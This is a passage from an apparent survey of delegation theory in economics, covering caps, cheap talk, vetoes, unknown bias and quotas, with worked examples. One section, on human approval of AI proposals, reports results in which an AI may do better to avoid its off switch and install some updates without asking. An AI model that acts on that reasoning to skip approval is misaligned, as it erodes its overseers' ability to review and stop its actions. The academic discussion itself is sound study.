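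In the numerical example, the principal also gains from a slight bias in the agent. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.02 and the principal moves the whole set up by 0.02, so that the gap runs from 0.40 to 0.64. The agent then has the same reason to learn the state as the unbiased agent had. If she learns nothing, she is indifferent between the two ends of the gap and by assumption chooses 0.40, which is closer to the principal's best guess of 0.5 than the unbiased agent's choice of 0.38. If she learns the state, she chooses an action 0.02 higher than the unbiased agent would, which raises the principal's loss very little. Overall, the principal's expected loss falls from 0.0151 to 0.0149.

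The agent's effort can also change the state itself, and the right limit then depends on how effort changes it. *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024) studies an agent who always learns the state and agrees with the principal about the best action in it, but bears the burden of effort alone. In one example, a manager opens a new branch, and working hard tends to attract more customers. Requiring her to hire a minimum number of staff encourages her to work hard, because she does not want to run a large branch with few customers.

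A gap works better when effort makes the outcome more uncertain. A bureaucrat might adapt an existing project, with a predictable result, or develop a new one that could turn out much better or much worse. A mayor who wants new projects can allow only generous funding or none. Moderate funding would suit an adapted project best, so forbidding it makes adapting less attractive. In other cases, the best rule is a ceiling, or both a floor and a ceiling. Gerardi and colleagues also find that inducing more effort sometimes requires giving the agent more discretion.

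### When the best set is too hard to find

So far, every action has been a number on a scale, but a firm choosing a machine, a supplier or a new employee may have no such scale. In *Algorithmic Delegation*, Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues study a principal who can offer any menu from a finite list of actions, with no restriction on how the two parties' preferences vary across states. They prove that finding the best menu is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding a menu guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best is hard.

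The problem becomes easier if the conflict over each action is the same in every state. For example, a firm and a machine operator may agree on how useful each machine would be for a given job, but only the firm cares about the price. The firm can then set a budget, which is a threshold on price. In the worst case, the best menu may be worth several times as much as the best threshold, but this ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely state. The bound on this ratio is thus about three times as large for 1,000 equally likely states as for 10. If the conflict only makes actions less attractive to the agent, and the agent's payoffs are never negative, the best threshold achieves at least half of the best possible value.

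Khodabakhsh and colleagues also consider the reverse case, where both parties know what each action is worth and only the agent's private costs depend on the state. For instance, everyone might know the benefits of each project, while only the team knows how much work each would take. The principal should then choose the action, since what the agent knows affects only the agent's own convenience.

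Their example of a budget has three machines and three equally likely jobs:

| Machine | Price | Value for job 1 | Value for job 2 | Value for job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The operator knows the job and wants the most useful machine, while the firm wants the highest value minus price. With a budget of 4, the operator picks C for job 1 and B for the other two, and the firm gets 10/3 on average. A budget of 1 allows only A and gives the firm the same average. The best menu offers A and C but forbids B, the middle-priced machine. The operator then picks C for job 1 and A for the other two, and the firm gets 4 on average.

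That result depends on how the operator breaks a tie, because A and C are equally useful to her for job 3. If she picked C, the firm's average would fall to 3, less than it gets with either budget.

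## Is it better to delegate or to ask for advice?

Instead of letting the manager choose the budget, head office could ask her what the branch needs and set the budget itself, or let her propose a budget that it can veto. The three arrangements differ in what head office promises. If it delegates, it promises to accept any budget she picks from the delegation set. If it asks for advice, it promises nothing and sets whichever budget looks best after hearing her. If it keeps a veto, it promises only that the branch will get a default budget, fixed in advance, when it rejects her proposal.

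### How much a biased adviser can reveal

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser with a known bias, whose listener then does whatever seems best for the listener. In equilibrium, where neither party could gain by behaving differently, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the state of the world lies in.

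In the uniform example with b = 0.2, the manager always wants $20,000 more than her branch needs. If head office believed exact reports, a manager whose branch needed $30,000 would report $50,000. If head office subtracted $20,000 from every report to correct for this, she would add $40,000. Head office would then want to subtract more, so no exact report would stay believable.

A vague report can be believable if the budgets that follow are far enough apart. Suppose the manager can report only "low", for needs below $10,000, or "high", for everything else. Head office then sets the budget at the average need in the reported range, which is $5,000 for "low" and $55,000 for "high". A manager whose branch needs exactly $10,000 would like to spend $30,000, which is equally far from both budgets. With any smaller need she prefers $5,000, and with any larger need she prefers $55,000, so she has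 no reason to lie.

The expected loss is the variance that remains within the two ranges, (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. That is less than the 0.083 head office would lose by ignoring her, but more than the 0.040 it would lose under full discretion or the 0.029 under the best cap.

She cannot do better by using more messages. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Here that difference is 0.8, which leaves no room for a third range. Once b reaches 1/4, there is no room for a second range either, and her advice is worthless. Even with a small bias, the parties can get stuck in an equilibrium where head office ignores her, so she has no reason to say anything informative.

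### Why delegation usually wins

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the bias is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform example, full discretion wins whenever informative advice is possible at all:

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Loss with best advice | Loss with full discretion | Loss with best cap |
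|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

With N messages and a bias of b, the loss from advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, while the loss from full discretion is b². With two messages, the loss from advice is 1/48 + b², which is 1/48 more than the loss from full discretion, whatever the bias. When b is small, the best N is close to 1/√(2b) and the loss from advice is close to b/3. Halving a small bias therefore roughly halves the loss from advice, but it cuts the loss from full discretion to a quarter.

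An agent who acts on her own misses the principal's preferred action by only her bias, b, in each state. If she only advises, she can credibly report just the range that the state falls in. These ranges can become much wider than b, because each must be 4b longer than the last and the increases add up. With a bias of 0.01, the top range covers about a quarter of all states.

When the agent's bias is large enough to make full discretion worse for the principal than a fixed action, the agent's advice is worthless too, so a principal that cannot cap the agent's action should decide alone.

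Any rule that turns reports into definite actions is equivalent to some delegation set. The two-message advice is equivalent to allowing only $5,000 and $55,000, so it can't beat the best set. It also can't match the best cap, because head office doesn't commit to anything when it only listens. If head office learned that the branch needed $30,000, it would give her exactly that instead of the $50,000 she could spend under the cap. She would foresee this, so she wouldn't reveal the exact need.

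### When advice does better

*Informational control and organizational design* shows that if a principal can limit how precisely an expert learns the state, taking advice from the less informed expert can be better than delegating to a fully informed one. Suppose the manager in our example can find out only whether the need is above or below $50,000. If it is below, her best guess is $25,000 and she would like to spend $45,000. Head office would allocate $25,000 after an honest report and $75,000 after a false one, so honesty gets her closer to the amount she wants. She would also report a high need honestly. The loss is 1/48, or 0.021, which is lower than under the best cap with a fully informed manager. This works only if the principal can control what the expert learns, and many principals consult experts because they have no such control.

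Asking for advice can also work better than delegating when the conflict of interest depends on the situation. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 466 participants, in which a worker knew which of four situations held and a manager did not. There were three possible projects, A, B and C. In three of the situations, the manager and worker preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager wanted A, the worker wanted C, and B was a compromise.

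With a 40% chance of conflict, the best delegation set allows A and B and earns the manager 70 points on average. Advice can earn about 75, in an equilibrium where the manager follows a recommendation of C 64% of the time and otherwise chooses A. The risk of getting A deters a worker in the conflict situation from always recommending C. A plain delegation set cannot include such a gamble.

Managers in the experiment kept the decision in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on how likely conflict was. Workers mostly told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and mostly lied otherwise. The theory predicts that managers will ignore all messages when the chance of conflict is 60%, but many still acted on them. Managers earned significantly more from advice than from delegation only when the chance of conflict was 40%. The experiment supports the theory better on how people delegate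 than on whether they do. Managers who had to delegate allowed 2.6 projects on average when conflict was least likely and 1.7 when it was most likely.

A mediator can also make advice more useful. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that the mediator should filter the adviser's information and add noise to it, but that mediation improves on direct talks only if the conflict is fairly strong.

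### Formal and real authority

All these comparisons assume that the agent knows the state and the principal does not. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) let both parties investigate, though doing so takes effort. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. If the two parties' interests are not too far apart, a principal with formal authority may still approve whatever the agent proposes, because some of the alternatives are very bad and the principal has not learned which. The agent then has real authority.

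Their model also shows why a principal might want to know less. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the principal and the agent's favourite is worth 80 on average. The agent tries harder when the principal is less likely to overrule her, so suppose also that her chance of finding her favourite equals the chance that the principal stays uninformed. If the principal learns about the projects 30% of the time, it chooses its own favourite in that 30% of cases. The agent's proposal goes ahead in another 49%, and nothing happens in the remaining 21%. The principal's average payoff is about 69, not counting the effort of investigating. If the principal is so busy that it can learn about the projects only 10% of the time, the agent's proposal goes ahead in 81% of cases and the average payoff rises to about 75.

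Giving the agent formal authority encourages her further, because she knows nobody can overrule her. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should keep the decisions it already understands well, since the agent's initiative adds little to them. For example, a company's headquarters might choose its main line of business and let divisions choose their own suppliers.

Who holds formal authority also affects how much advice the principal gets. An agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's will withhold facts that would help the principal investigate, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule her. If the agent has the final say, she can share those facts safely, and the principal may find a good project when she finds none.

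### A veto with the right default

Dessein found that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose the manager with the $20,000 bias proposes a budget, and the branch gets $30,000 if head office rejects it. If she always proposed the budget she prefers, she would ask for $60,000 when the branch needs $40,000. Head office would work out the true need and veto the proposal, because $30,000 is closer to what the branch needs.

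She therefore has to disguise what she knows. In one equilibrium, managers whose branches need between $50,000 and $90,000 all propose $110,000. Head office can tell only that these branches need $70,000 on average, so it is just willing to approve. The loss is about 0.083, roughly the same as with no delegation.

The default causes this problem, and a better default removes it. Mylovanov (2008), in *Veto-based delegation*, proved that a principal can do as well with a veto as with the best delegation rule, if it chooses the right default. In the uniform example, that default is 1 − b, the same as the best cap. With a default of $80,000, a manager who needs $30,000 proposes $50,000. Head office would rather give her $30,000, but it can only approve $50,000 or impose $80,000, so it approves. For the same reason, it approves every proposal up to $80,000, and it vetoes anything higher.

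Head office no longer needs to promise to accept her choices, because accepting them is in its own interest. But this works only if head office cannot make a counter-offer. If it could also impose $40,000, it would use that option to correct her bias, and she would stop making honest proposals. Mylovanov's working paper (2004) shows that 1 − b is the only default that reproduces the best cap in this example. The default must therefore be more extreme when the agent's bias is smaller.

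The working paper shows more generally that a veto can reproduce the outcome of every delegation set unless the agent wants too much in some low state and too little in some higher one, as the factory manager who responds too weakly to demand does. Even then, a veto may reproduce the best outcome.

Vetoes have a practical advantage, since the principal only has to specify a default instead of every permitted action. Under one British procedure, a regulation becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. But the same veto rule can have several equilibria, and the parties may settle into a bad one. In Dessein's comparison, as Mylovanov restates it, full discretion is better than a veto with default p₀ whenever the bias b is at most (1 − p₀)/3. With a bias of $20,000, this holds for every default up to $40,000.

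A veto can work better than delegation when it discourages the agent from proposing poor projects. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino finds that a veto beats delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if the agent would otherwise carry out low-quality projects and such projects are common enough.

### When the proposer should offer a menu

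Sometimes the informed party holds the veto. For example, a legislature may not know how much spending a president will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) examines what a proposer should offer such a president. In the model, the proposer always wants the action to be 1, a veto leaves it at 0, and only the veto player knows which action she likes best.

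Suppose the legislature wants to spend $1 billion and its loss is the square of any shortfall in billions, while the president's ideal amount is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 billion. If the legislature must offer a single amount, its best choice is about $667 million. A president who wants less than half of that prefers no spending, so the president vetoes the bill a third of the time, and spending averages $444 million. If the bill instead lets the president spend any amount up to $1 billion, the president never vetoes it and spending averages $500 million. The legislature's expected loss falls from 0.41 to 0.33, and the president always gets the ideal amount.

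Kartik and colleagues show that this full menu is the best offer if the veto player's ideal point is never more likely to be higher than lower. If higher ideal points are more likely and the proposer cares only about the average action, it should offer only its own favourite. Between these cases, the best menu often consists of every action above some minimum. That minimum rises as the veto player's preferences become more likely to match the proposer's, because a veto becomes less of a threat. A closer ally therefore gets less discretion, the reverse of the ally principle. This happens because the proposer offers choice to avoid a veto and gains nothing from the veto player's expertise.

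The proposer must also be able to commit to its menu. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer who can make a new offer after each rejection. A patient veto player can then hold out for better terms, which may remove most of the proposer's power. Under some conditions, however, there are also equilibria in which the proposer does as well as if it could commit.

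### Human approval of an AI's proposals

A person who must approve an AI system's actions holds a veto, and the default is usually to do nothing. This is a poor default in the uniform example, where the agent always wants to do more than the principal does. Dessein's comparison implies that a veto with a default of zero is worse than full discretion for any bias up to 1/3. Doing nothing may still be the sensible default if an AI's worst proposals could cause serious harm, which the example leaves out. Aghion and Tirole's argument also applies, because a reviewer with hundreds of proposals to check and little time for each keeps formal authority but leaves most of the real authority to the AI.

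*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal account of why an AI would accept such a veto. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. It wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 1.5, because the human blocks the action if it is harmful, so the robot prefers to wait.

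That argument assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that even an AI with the same goals as a perfectly rational human may do better to avoid the off switch. For example, suppose an AI knows which of two equally likely software updates is ready, and an engineer knows whether the day is busy or quiet, which is also equally likely:

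| Update | Value on a busy day | Value on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10 | −1 |
| Upgrade | −12 | 6 |

If the AI always asks for approval but cannot say which update is ready, the engineer refuses on busy days and approves on quiet ones, for an average value of 1.25. If it installs patches without asking and seeks approval only for upgrades, she knows every request concerns an upgrade, and the average rises to 3.75. If it could tell her which update was ready, always asking would be best, with an average of 4. In Garber and colleagues' model, more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but limited communication can make the AI defer less often than it would with no communication.

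The person giving approval may also be the biased party. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal who can act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the decision to a human with extra information. Suppose a child-protection agency wants to investigate any report with more than a 30% chance of being serious, but a social worker who finds investigations burdensome acts only above 50%. If the algorithm puts the chance at 40%, passing the case on helps the agency only if her information could move that figure either below 30% or above 50%. If it could only lower the figure to 35% or raise it to 45%, she would never investigate, and the agency would do better to investigate without consulting her.

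## What if the agent's bias is unknown?

If head office knows that its manager always wants $20,000 more than her branch needs, it can set the best cap, $80,000, but it will rarely know her bias so exactly. A new manager may turn out to be extravagant or thrifty, and head office has to set the limits before it finds out. Economists who have modelled this uncertainty reach different conclusions about whether it calls for tighter or looser limits, depending on what they assume the principal still knows.

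### A manager who may lean either way

Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, consider voters who write a constitution before they know which politician will govern under it. One of their examples is defence spending. The politician will know how serious the external threat is, and she may want to spend more or less than the median voter would given that threat. The voters know only the probabilities of different threats and biases. The median voter's ideal spending is equally likely to be anything within ε of its average, and the politician's bias is equally likely to be anything from −τ to τ, where τ is smaller than ε. Laussel and Long prove that the best delegation set is a single range. Its cap is τ/2 below the highest spending the median voter could want, and its floor is τ/2 above the lowest.

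If a branch's needs are equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000 and its bias is somewhere between −$20,000 and $20,000, the floor is $10,000 and the cap is $90,000. If the bias could be twice as large in either direction, the limits would tighten to $20,000 and $80,000. More uncertainty about the bias narrows the permitted range. More uncertainty about the state still widens it, as when the bias is known.

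The cap comes down for the same reason as when a known bias grows. The more managers' tastes vary, the less head office can infer about a branch's needs from its manager's wish to spend a lot. In this example, the two limits reduce head office's expected loss from 0.0133 under full discretion to 0.0111, in the units used earlier. With a fixed budget, the expected loss would be 0.083.

These limits are tight only compared with those for an unbiased manager, who needs none. A manager with a known bias of $20,000 would face a cap of $80,000, which is lower than the cap for a manager whose bias could be anything up to $20,000 in either direction. Some discretion remains valuable even when the bias is very uncertain. As τ approaches ε, full discretion becomes no better for the voters than fixing the policy, but the best limits still let the politician choose from half the range of policies the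 median voter might want.

Laussel and Long leave out elections, which might restrain a politician who hopes to keep her job. They also assume that what she wants rises and falls with what voters want, unlike models in which an AI is either aligned or hostile.

### One limit, or a choice of limits

A manager usually knows her own tastes before she learns what her branch needs this year. Head office might therefore offer several delegation sets and ask her to pick one in advance, hoping that extravagant and thrifty managers will pick differently. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) examines when this works. It assumes that the state is uniformly distributed, that every possible bias is upward or zero, and that each party's loss is the size of the error raised to a power ℓ (ℓ = 2 gives squared error).

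If ℓ is at least 2, no menu does better than a single cap for everyone, however many types of agent there are and however likely each one is. With squared errors, and provided every type sometimes gets her preferred action, the best cap is 1 − √E[b²], where E[b²] is the average of the squared biases. If the manager's bias is equally likely to be $10,000 or $40,000, the cap is about $70,800, whereas a manager with a known bias of $25,000, the average of the two, would get $75,000. Uncertainty lowers the cap because more biased managers reach it more often, so their biases get more weight in setting it.

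Head office would like to give the extravagant manager a lower cap than the thrifty one, but if it offered both caps, she would choose the higher one. To deter her, it can put a gap in the set of spending levels that has the higher cap. But the gap makes the thrifty manager's spending follow her branch's needs less closely. Under squared or steeper losses, head office loses more from this than it gains from the lower cap.

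When ℓ is below 2 and every bias is below 1/2, a menu is better. Suppose losses are simply proportional to the error and the two biases are as before. The best single cap is $75,000. Head office could instead offer these two sets:

- any sum up to $40,000, or any sum from $60,000 to $75,000
- any sum from $40,000 to $73,500

The manager with the small bias picks the first set because her branch often needs little. The manager with the large bias never wants less than $40,000, so the floor in the second set does not constrain her, and she accepts a slightly lower cap to avoid the gap in the first. The gap raises some of the small-bias manager's spending and lowers the rest by the same amount on average, and with proportional losses these changes cancel out for head office. The lower cap on the large-bias manager reduces head office's expected loss, but only by about 0.6%.

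The less biased manager thus gets the more extreme options, the opposite of what one might guess from the menu. Tanner mentions that American regional telephone companies could choose between earnings-sharing plans and price caps, so regulators sometimes offer menus. The case for a single cap also depends on the ban on payments. In an example with squared errors, Tanner finds that a principal who can attach payments to the sets often does better by offering a choice among them.

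### Not knowing how the agent reacts to a limit

Laussel and Long's voters can predict that a politician with any given bias, if she can't have the policy she wants, will choose the closest one the constitution allows. Tanner's principal can make the same kind of prediction. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) studies a principal who can't predict what an agent with a given bias will choose when her preferred option is ruled out.

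In their model, the principal knows how likely each state is and which action the agent would like best in each one, so it knows the bias exactly. But it doesn't know how the agent ranks the other actions. If a manager would like to spend $45,000 but may spend only $40,000 or $60,000, head office can't be sure that she will choose $40,000, because she may mind having too little equipment much more than having too much.

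The principal has no probabilities for these rankings, so it applies the *max-min criterion*, choosing the rule with the highest worst-case expected payoff. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) offers a general framework for designers in this position, who have probabilities for some of what the agent knows and prepare for the worst about the rest.

On a single scale, the worst case arises only at gaps. An agent whose favourite action lies in a gap might go to either end of it, but one whose favourite lies above a cap will choose the cap, provided she likes actions less the further they are from her favourite in a given direction. Filling a gap helps the principal because the agent then takes her favourite action, which lies between the two ends and so cannot be worse for the principal than the worse of the two. So a single range is always best on a scale, and it is the range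 the principal would choose if it knew the ranking but could offer only single ranges.

For the factory manager who responds too weakly to demand, allowing only a cut of 15 units or a rise of 15 was best because she would pick whichever was closer to what she wanted. If she instead always picked the wrong direction, the expected squared error would rise from 75 to 975, compared with 133 under full discretion. A head office that knows nothing about how she ranks the options should therefore give her full discretion.

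When a decision has several parts, not knowing how the agent ranks the options can increase her discretion or remove it. In a 2025 presentation of the work, Alonso and colleagues describe an agent who chooses a point in a disc of radius 1. She could be a manager adjusting two budgets at once, where the centre of the disc means no change. In every state, head office wants to move in the same direction as she does but only a fraction λ as far. Suppose first that she always chooses the allowed point closest to the one she wants, that head office's loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the point it wants, and that the distance she wants to move is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best delegation set is then a smaller disc of radius λ/(2 − λ), which is 0.43 if λ is 0.6 and 0.25 if λ is 0.4.

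If head office doesn't know her ranking, a manager who wants to go beyond the smaller disc might choose a point some way round its edge, with a quite different mix of the two budgets. The best rule then gives her full discretion if λ is above 1/2 and none if it is below. With λ = 0.6, she can make adjustments larger than 0.6, which head office would not want in any state. With λ = 0.4, she loses the small amount of freedom she would otherwise have had.

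Alonso and colleagues also consider an agent who makes many decisions and shares the principal's preferences about some of them. Limiting the contested decisions might lead her to distort the others. With squared errors and states that are close to uniform, their formula implies that full discretion is best if there are more than about 12 agreed decisions for each contested one. They call this a version of the ally principle, since an agent who agrees with the principal on enough decisions gets freedom on all of them. The result depends on the principal taking seriously the risk that the agent would spoil decisions on which they agree. If the principal knew that the agent treated each decision separately, it could cap the contested ones without this risk.

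This is consistent with Laussel and Long. Their voters cannot predict what a politician will do without limits, but they can predict how each type of politician will respond to a limit, so limits reduce their risk. In *Robust Delegation*, the principal can predict exactly what the agent will do without limits, and imposing them makes her behaviour unpredictable. On a single scale, the two models recommend the same kind of limit, because a cap or a floor leaves no doubt about what a restricted agent will do. Alonso and colleagues find that a set of permitted actions without gaps is still best if the principal knows only a range in which the agent's favourite action lies.

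### Not knowing which states are likely

All these principals know the probabilities of the states. The principal that He and colleagues study knows only the range of possible states, like a firm entering a new market, and at first also knows that the agent has an upward bias of b. This principal uses *minimax regret*, choosing the rule that minimizes the largest shortfall from what it could achieve with full information. A principal with full information would lose nothing in this model, so regret equals the loss, and the max-min criterion would select the same rule.

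A plain cap then loses its advantage, because it does not restrain the agent in low states. If a fixed set contains the action the agent likes best in some state, she takes it in that state, and the principal's regret is b². He and colleagues show that a set with no such action does even worse in some state, unless it leads to the same action in every state. The best constant action is 1/2, which gives a regret of 1/4 in the two extreme states. The best fixed set therefore gives full discretion if b is below 1/2 and none if b is above it.

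The principal can do better by choosing the delegation set at random. In He and colleagues' example, b is 1/2, so the best fixed set has a regret of 1/4. Suppose instead that with probability 1/3 the principal allows only the action 1/4, and with probability 2/3 the principal allows any action from 1/2 to 1. The agent sees which set she has before she chooses an action.

| State | Loss if only 1/4 is allowed | Loss if 1/2 to 1 is allowed | Average loss |
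|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The two sets do badly in different states, so the largest loss, averaged over draws, is only 3/16. The loss from a single draw can be larger. In state 1, the principal loses 9/16 a third of the time, more than twice the largest loss under the best fixed set. The principal must also accept the draw, because the guarantee fails if it draws again whenever it dislikes the result.

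### A default, a gap and a random range

The best random rule has a more elaborate form. One action, the default, is always available. The actions just above it are always forbidden. Beyond this gap the agent may get a range of further actions, whose floor and ceiling the principal draws at random, and in some draws she gets only the default. He and colleagues derive the default as

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

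The gap runs from a₀ to at least 2b − a₀, and the largest regret is a₀². For b = 1/2, the default a₀ is 0.408 and the gap extends to at least 0.592. The largest regret is then 0.166, compared with 0.188 for the simpler lottery and 0.25 for the best fixed set.

The gap keeps the agent at the default when the state is low. In state 0 she would like 0.5, which is equally far from the default, 0.408, and the floor of the range, 0.592. Under the model's assumptions, she breaks the tie in the principal's favour and stays at the default. If the principal allowed 0.45, she would take that instead. In higher states she is more willing to choose from the range above the gap, and whether she does depends on where that range begins.

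Randomness can partly replace payments. With squared errors, each party cares only about the average action and the variance of the action. An agent in a low state would like the higher average action meant for higher states, but it comes with more variance, which deters her. In the example with b = 1/2, the average action rises from 0.408 in state 0 to 0.75 in state 1/2, while the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.32. The principal also dislikes variance, so it keeps the average at 0.75 in states above 1/2.

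He and colleagues show that the principal can get the same results with an approval procedure. The principal first announces the randomly drawn floor. The agent then keeps the default or applies for more. A lottery decides whether her application succeeds, and if it does, she chooses freely within the range. They compare this to firms that release large sums only after a project has passed a review, and suggest it could help explain why investment tends to be either very low or fairly high. The comparison is loose because a real review depends on the project's merits, not on chance.

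### When only an upper bound on the bias is known

The same rule is still best if the principal knows only that the bias lies between 0 and b, even if the bias varies with the state in an unknown way. The bias might always be b, so no rule can guarantee a regret below a₀². It remains to check that a smaller bias never increases the rule's worst-case regret.

An agent with a smaller bias behaves as an agent with bias b would in a lower state. For example, an unbiased agent in state 0.8 wants the action 0.8, as does an agent with a bias of 0.5 in state 0.3. Under the rule, the average action in state 0.3 is well above 0.3, so it suits state 0.8 at least as well as state 0.3. A less biased agent who wants an action below b takes the default, which is never further than a₀ from the true state.

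This protection leaves the principal worse off when the agent turns out to be less biased than feared. With b = 1/2, an unbiased agent in state 1 would choose exactly the right action if given full discretion. Under the rule, the expected loss in that state is 0.166, the highest it ever gets. A principal who had probabilities for the bias could allow for a good chance that the agent is unbiased. But this rule depends only on the largest possible bias, so learning that most agents are trustworthy would not change it.

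### What a known average changes

The gap disappears if the principal also knows the average state and that average exceeds the bias, and the best rule is then Jia's random cap. Suppose head office knows that branches need $50,000 on average and that the manager's bias is $20,000. It should set the cap at $100,000 half the time, at $50,000 about 4% of the time, and otherwise somewhere in between, with higher caps more likely.

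The table shows how the best rule and its expected loss depend on what the principal knows. The first row gives the expected loss under the known distribution, and the other two give the largest expected loss the states could cause.

| What the principal knows | Best rule | Loss, b = 0.2 | Loss with best fixed set, b = 0.2 | Loss, b = 0.4 | Loss with best fixed set, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
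| All states are equally likely | Cap at 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| The average state is 0.5 | Random cap | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| States lie between 0 and 1 | Default, gap and random range | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.126 | 0.160 |

When the bias is 0.2, a principal who knows only the range of states gains almost nothing by randomising. Full discretion guarantees a loss of at most 0.040, and the best lottery lowers that to 0.039. Randomising becomes worthwhile when the bias is large. Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but says a lender could get a similar effect by setting different repayment limits for comparable borrowers.

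The default and gap protect the principal in the lowest states. Knowing the average state removes the need for the gap because it limits how often low states can occur. If the average is above the bias, the worst distribution against a random cap puts no weight on the lowest states, so they need no special protection. If the average is below the bias, a random cap alone is not enough, and Jia's best rule adds a lottery over the final action. The worst average for the principal equals He and colleagues' default, a₀, and at that average Jia's guarantee matches theirs.

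The gap also depends on how the bias changes with the state. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) lets the bias rise or fall with the state and allows any lottery over actions. If the bias is small in low states and grows, the best rule can give the agent her favourite action in low states, a different lottery for each state in the middle, and a single lottery for all high states. When the bias rises in a straight line, a random cap with no gap achieves the same result. For instance, such a cap is the best rule for an agent who wants 0.1 more than the principal in state 0 and 0.6 more in state 1.

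McGovern and colleagues also cover agents who want too much in some states and too little in others. If the agent responds too weakly to changes in the state, like the factory manager, the best rule uses a lottery even in the state where both parties want the same action. A guaranteed outcome there would also attract agents in neighbouring states, and the principal wants those agents to choose something more extreme.

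A principal who delegates several decisions may also not know how the states in those decisions are related. McGovern and colleagues find that the principal should then apply the best rule for a single decision to each one separately, provided the conflict takes essentially the same form in every decision. The principal gains nothing by linking the decisions, because all the states might move together. By contrast, Alexander Frankel found that linking decisions through quotas can be best when the principal knows the probabilities of the states but not the agent's preferences.

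## How should limits work across many decisions?

If one manager runs ten branches, head office can cap her spending at each branch or cap the total. With a cap on each branch, she can still overspend, up to the cap, at branches that need little. With a cap on the total, overspending at one branch leaves less for the others, so she has a reason to put the money where the need is greatest.

### Grading ten students

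Suppose a school asks a teacher to mark ten students out of 100. Each student is equally likely to deserve any mark from 0 to 100, independently of the others, and only the teacher can judge which. The school suspects that she is biased but doesn't know how. It gives her ten marks, 9, 18, 27 and so on up to 91, and she must use each once. On average, the weakest of ten such students deserves 9, the next weakest 18, and so on.

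A lenient teacher will still put her students in the right order. Suppose she has two marks left to give, 73 and 45, and two students left to grade, Ana, who deserves 80, and Ben, who deserves 50. She would like to give each of them 20 points more than they deserve, which would be 100 and 70. If her dissatisfaction is the sum of the squared distances from those marks, it is 27² + 25² = 1,354 when Ana gets the 73 and 55² + 3² = 3,034 when Ben does. She therefore gives the higher mark to Ana, although both marks are lower than she would like.

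The school's typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error, is then about 12 marks. It would be 29 if the school gave everyone 50. If the school knew that the teacher always wanted to add 20 marks, it could cap every mark at 80, but its typical error would still be 17.

### Why an unknown bias stops mattering

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies a principal who knows how likely each state is but not what the agent wants. The principal chooses the rule with the best worst-case result across the agent's possible preferences (the max-min criterion). The aim is a rule under which every possible agent behaves as if she shared the principal's preferences.

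The list of marks has this property for any teacher who values a given increase in a mark at least as much when the student is better, a condition called increasing differences. Lenient and harsh teachers can both satisfy it, and so can a teacher who fails too many students and gives too many top marks. All of them would give the higher of two marks to the better student.

The school can fix the marks before anyone has seen the class without worsening its worst case. Suppose it also offered a more generous list for strong classes. A teacher who cares far more about high marks than about who gets them would always pick the generous list, so her choice would reveal nothing about the class, and the school could have picked that list itself. Frankel's 2011 working-paper version uses this argument to prove that no rule has a better worst case than the best list if the teacher's preferences could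 be any of those the model allows. Bonuses wouldn't help either, because the school doesn't know how she weighs money against marks.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) examines a related problem, in which the informed party chooses what evidence to provide. It divides the principal's regret into a loss from the other party's strategic behaviour and a loss from using a rule that doesn't suit the facts. The optimal rule is a quota, which removes all of the strategic loss and accepts some of the other, rather than a compromise between the two.

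A principal who knows more about the bias can fix less. Suppose the school knows that the teacher wants to add the same number of marks, λ, to every student's mark, though λ could be any number, positive or negative. Her payoff from giving mark a to a student who deserves θ is
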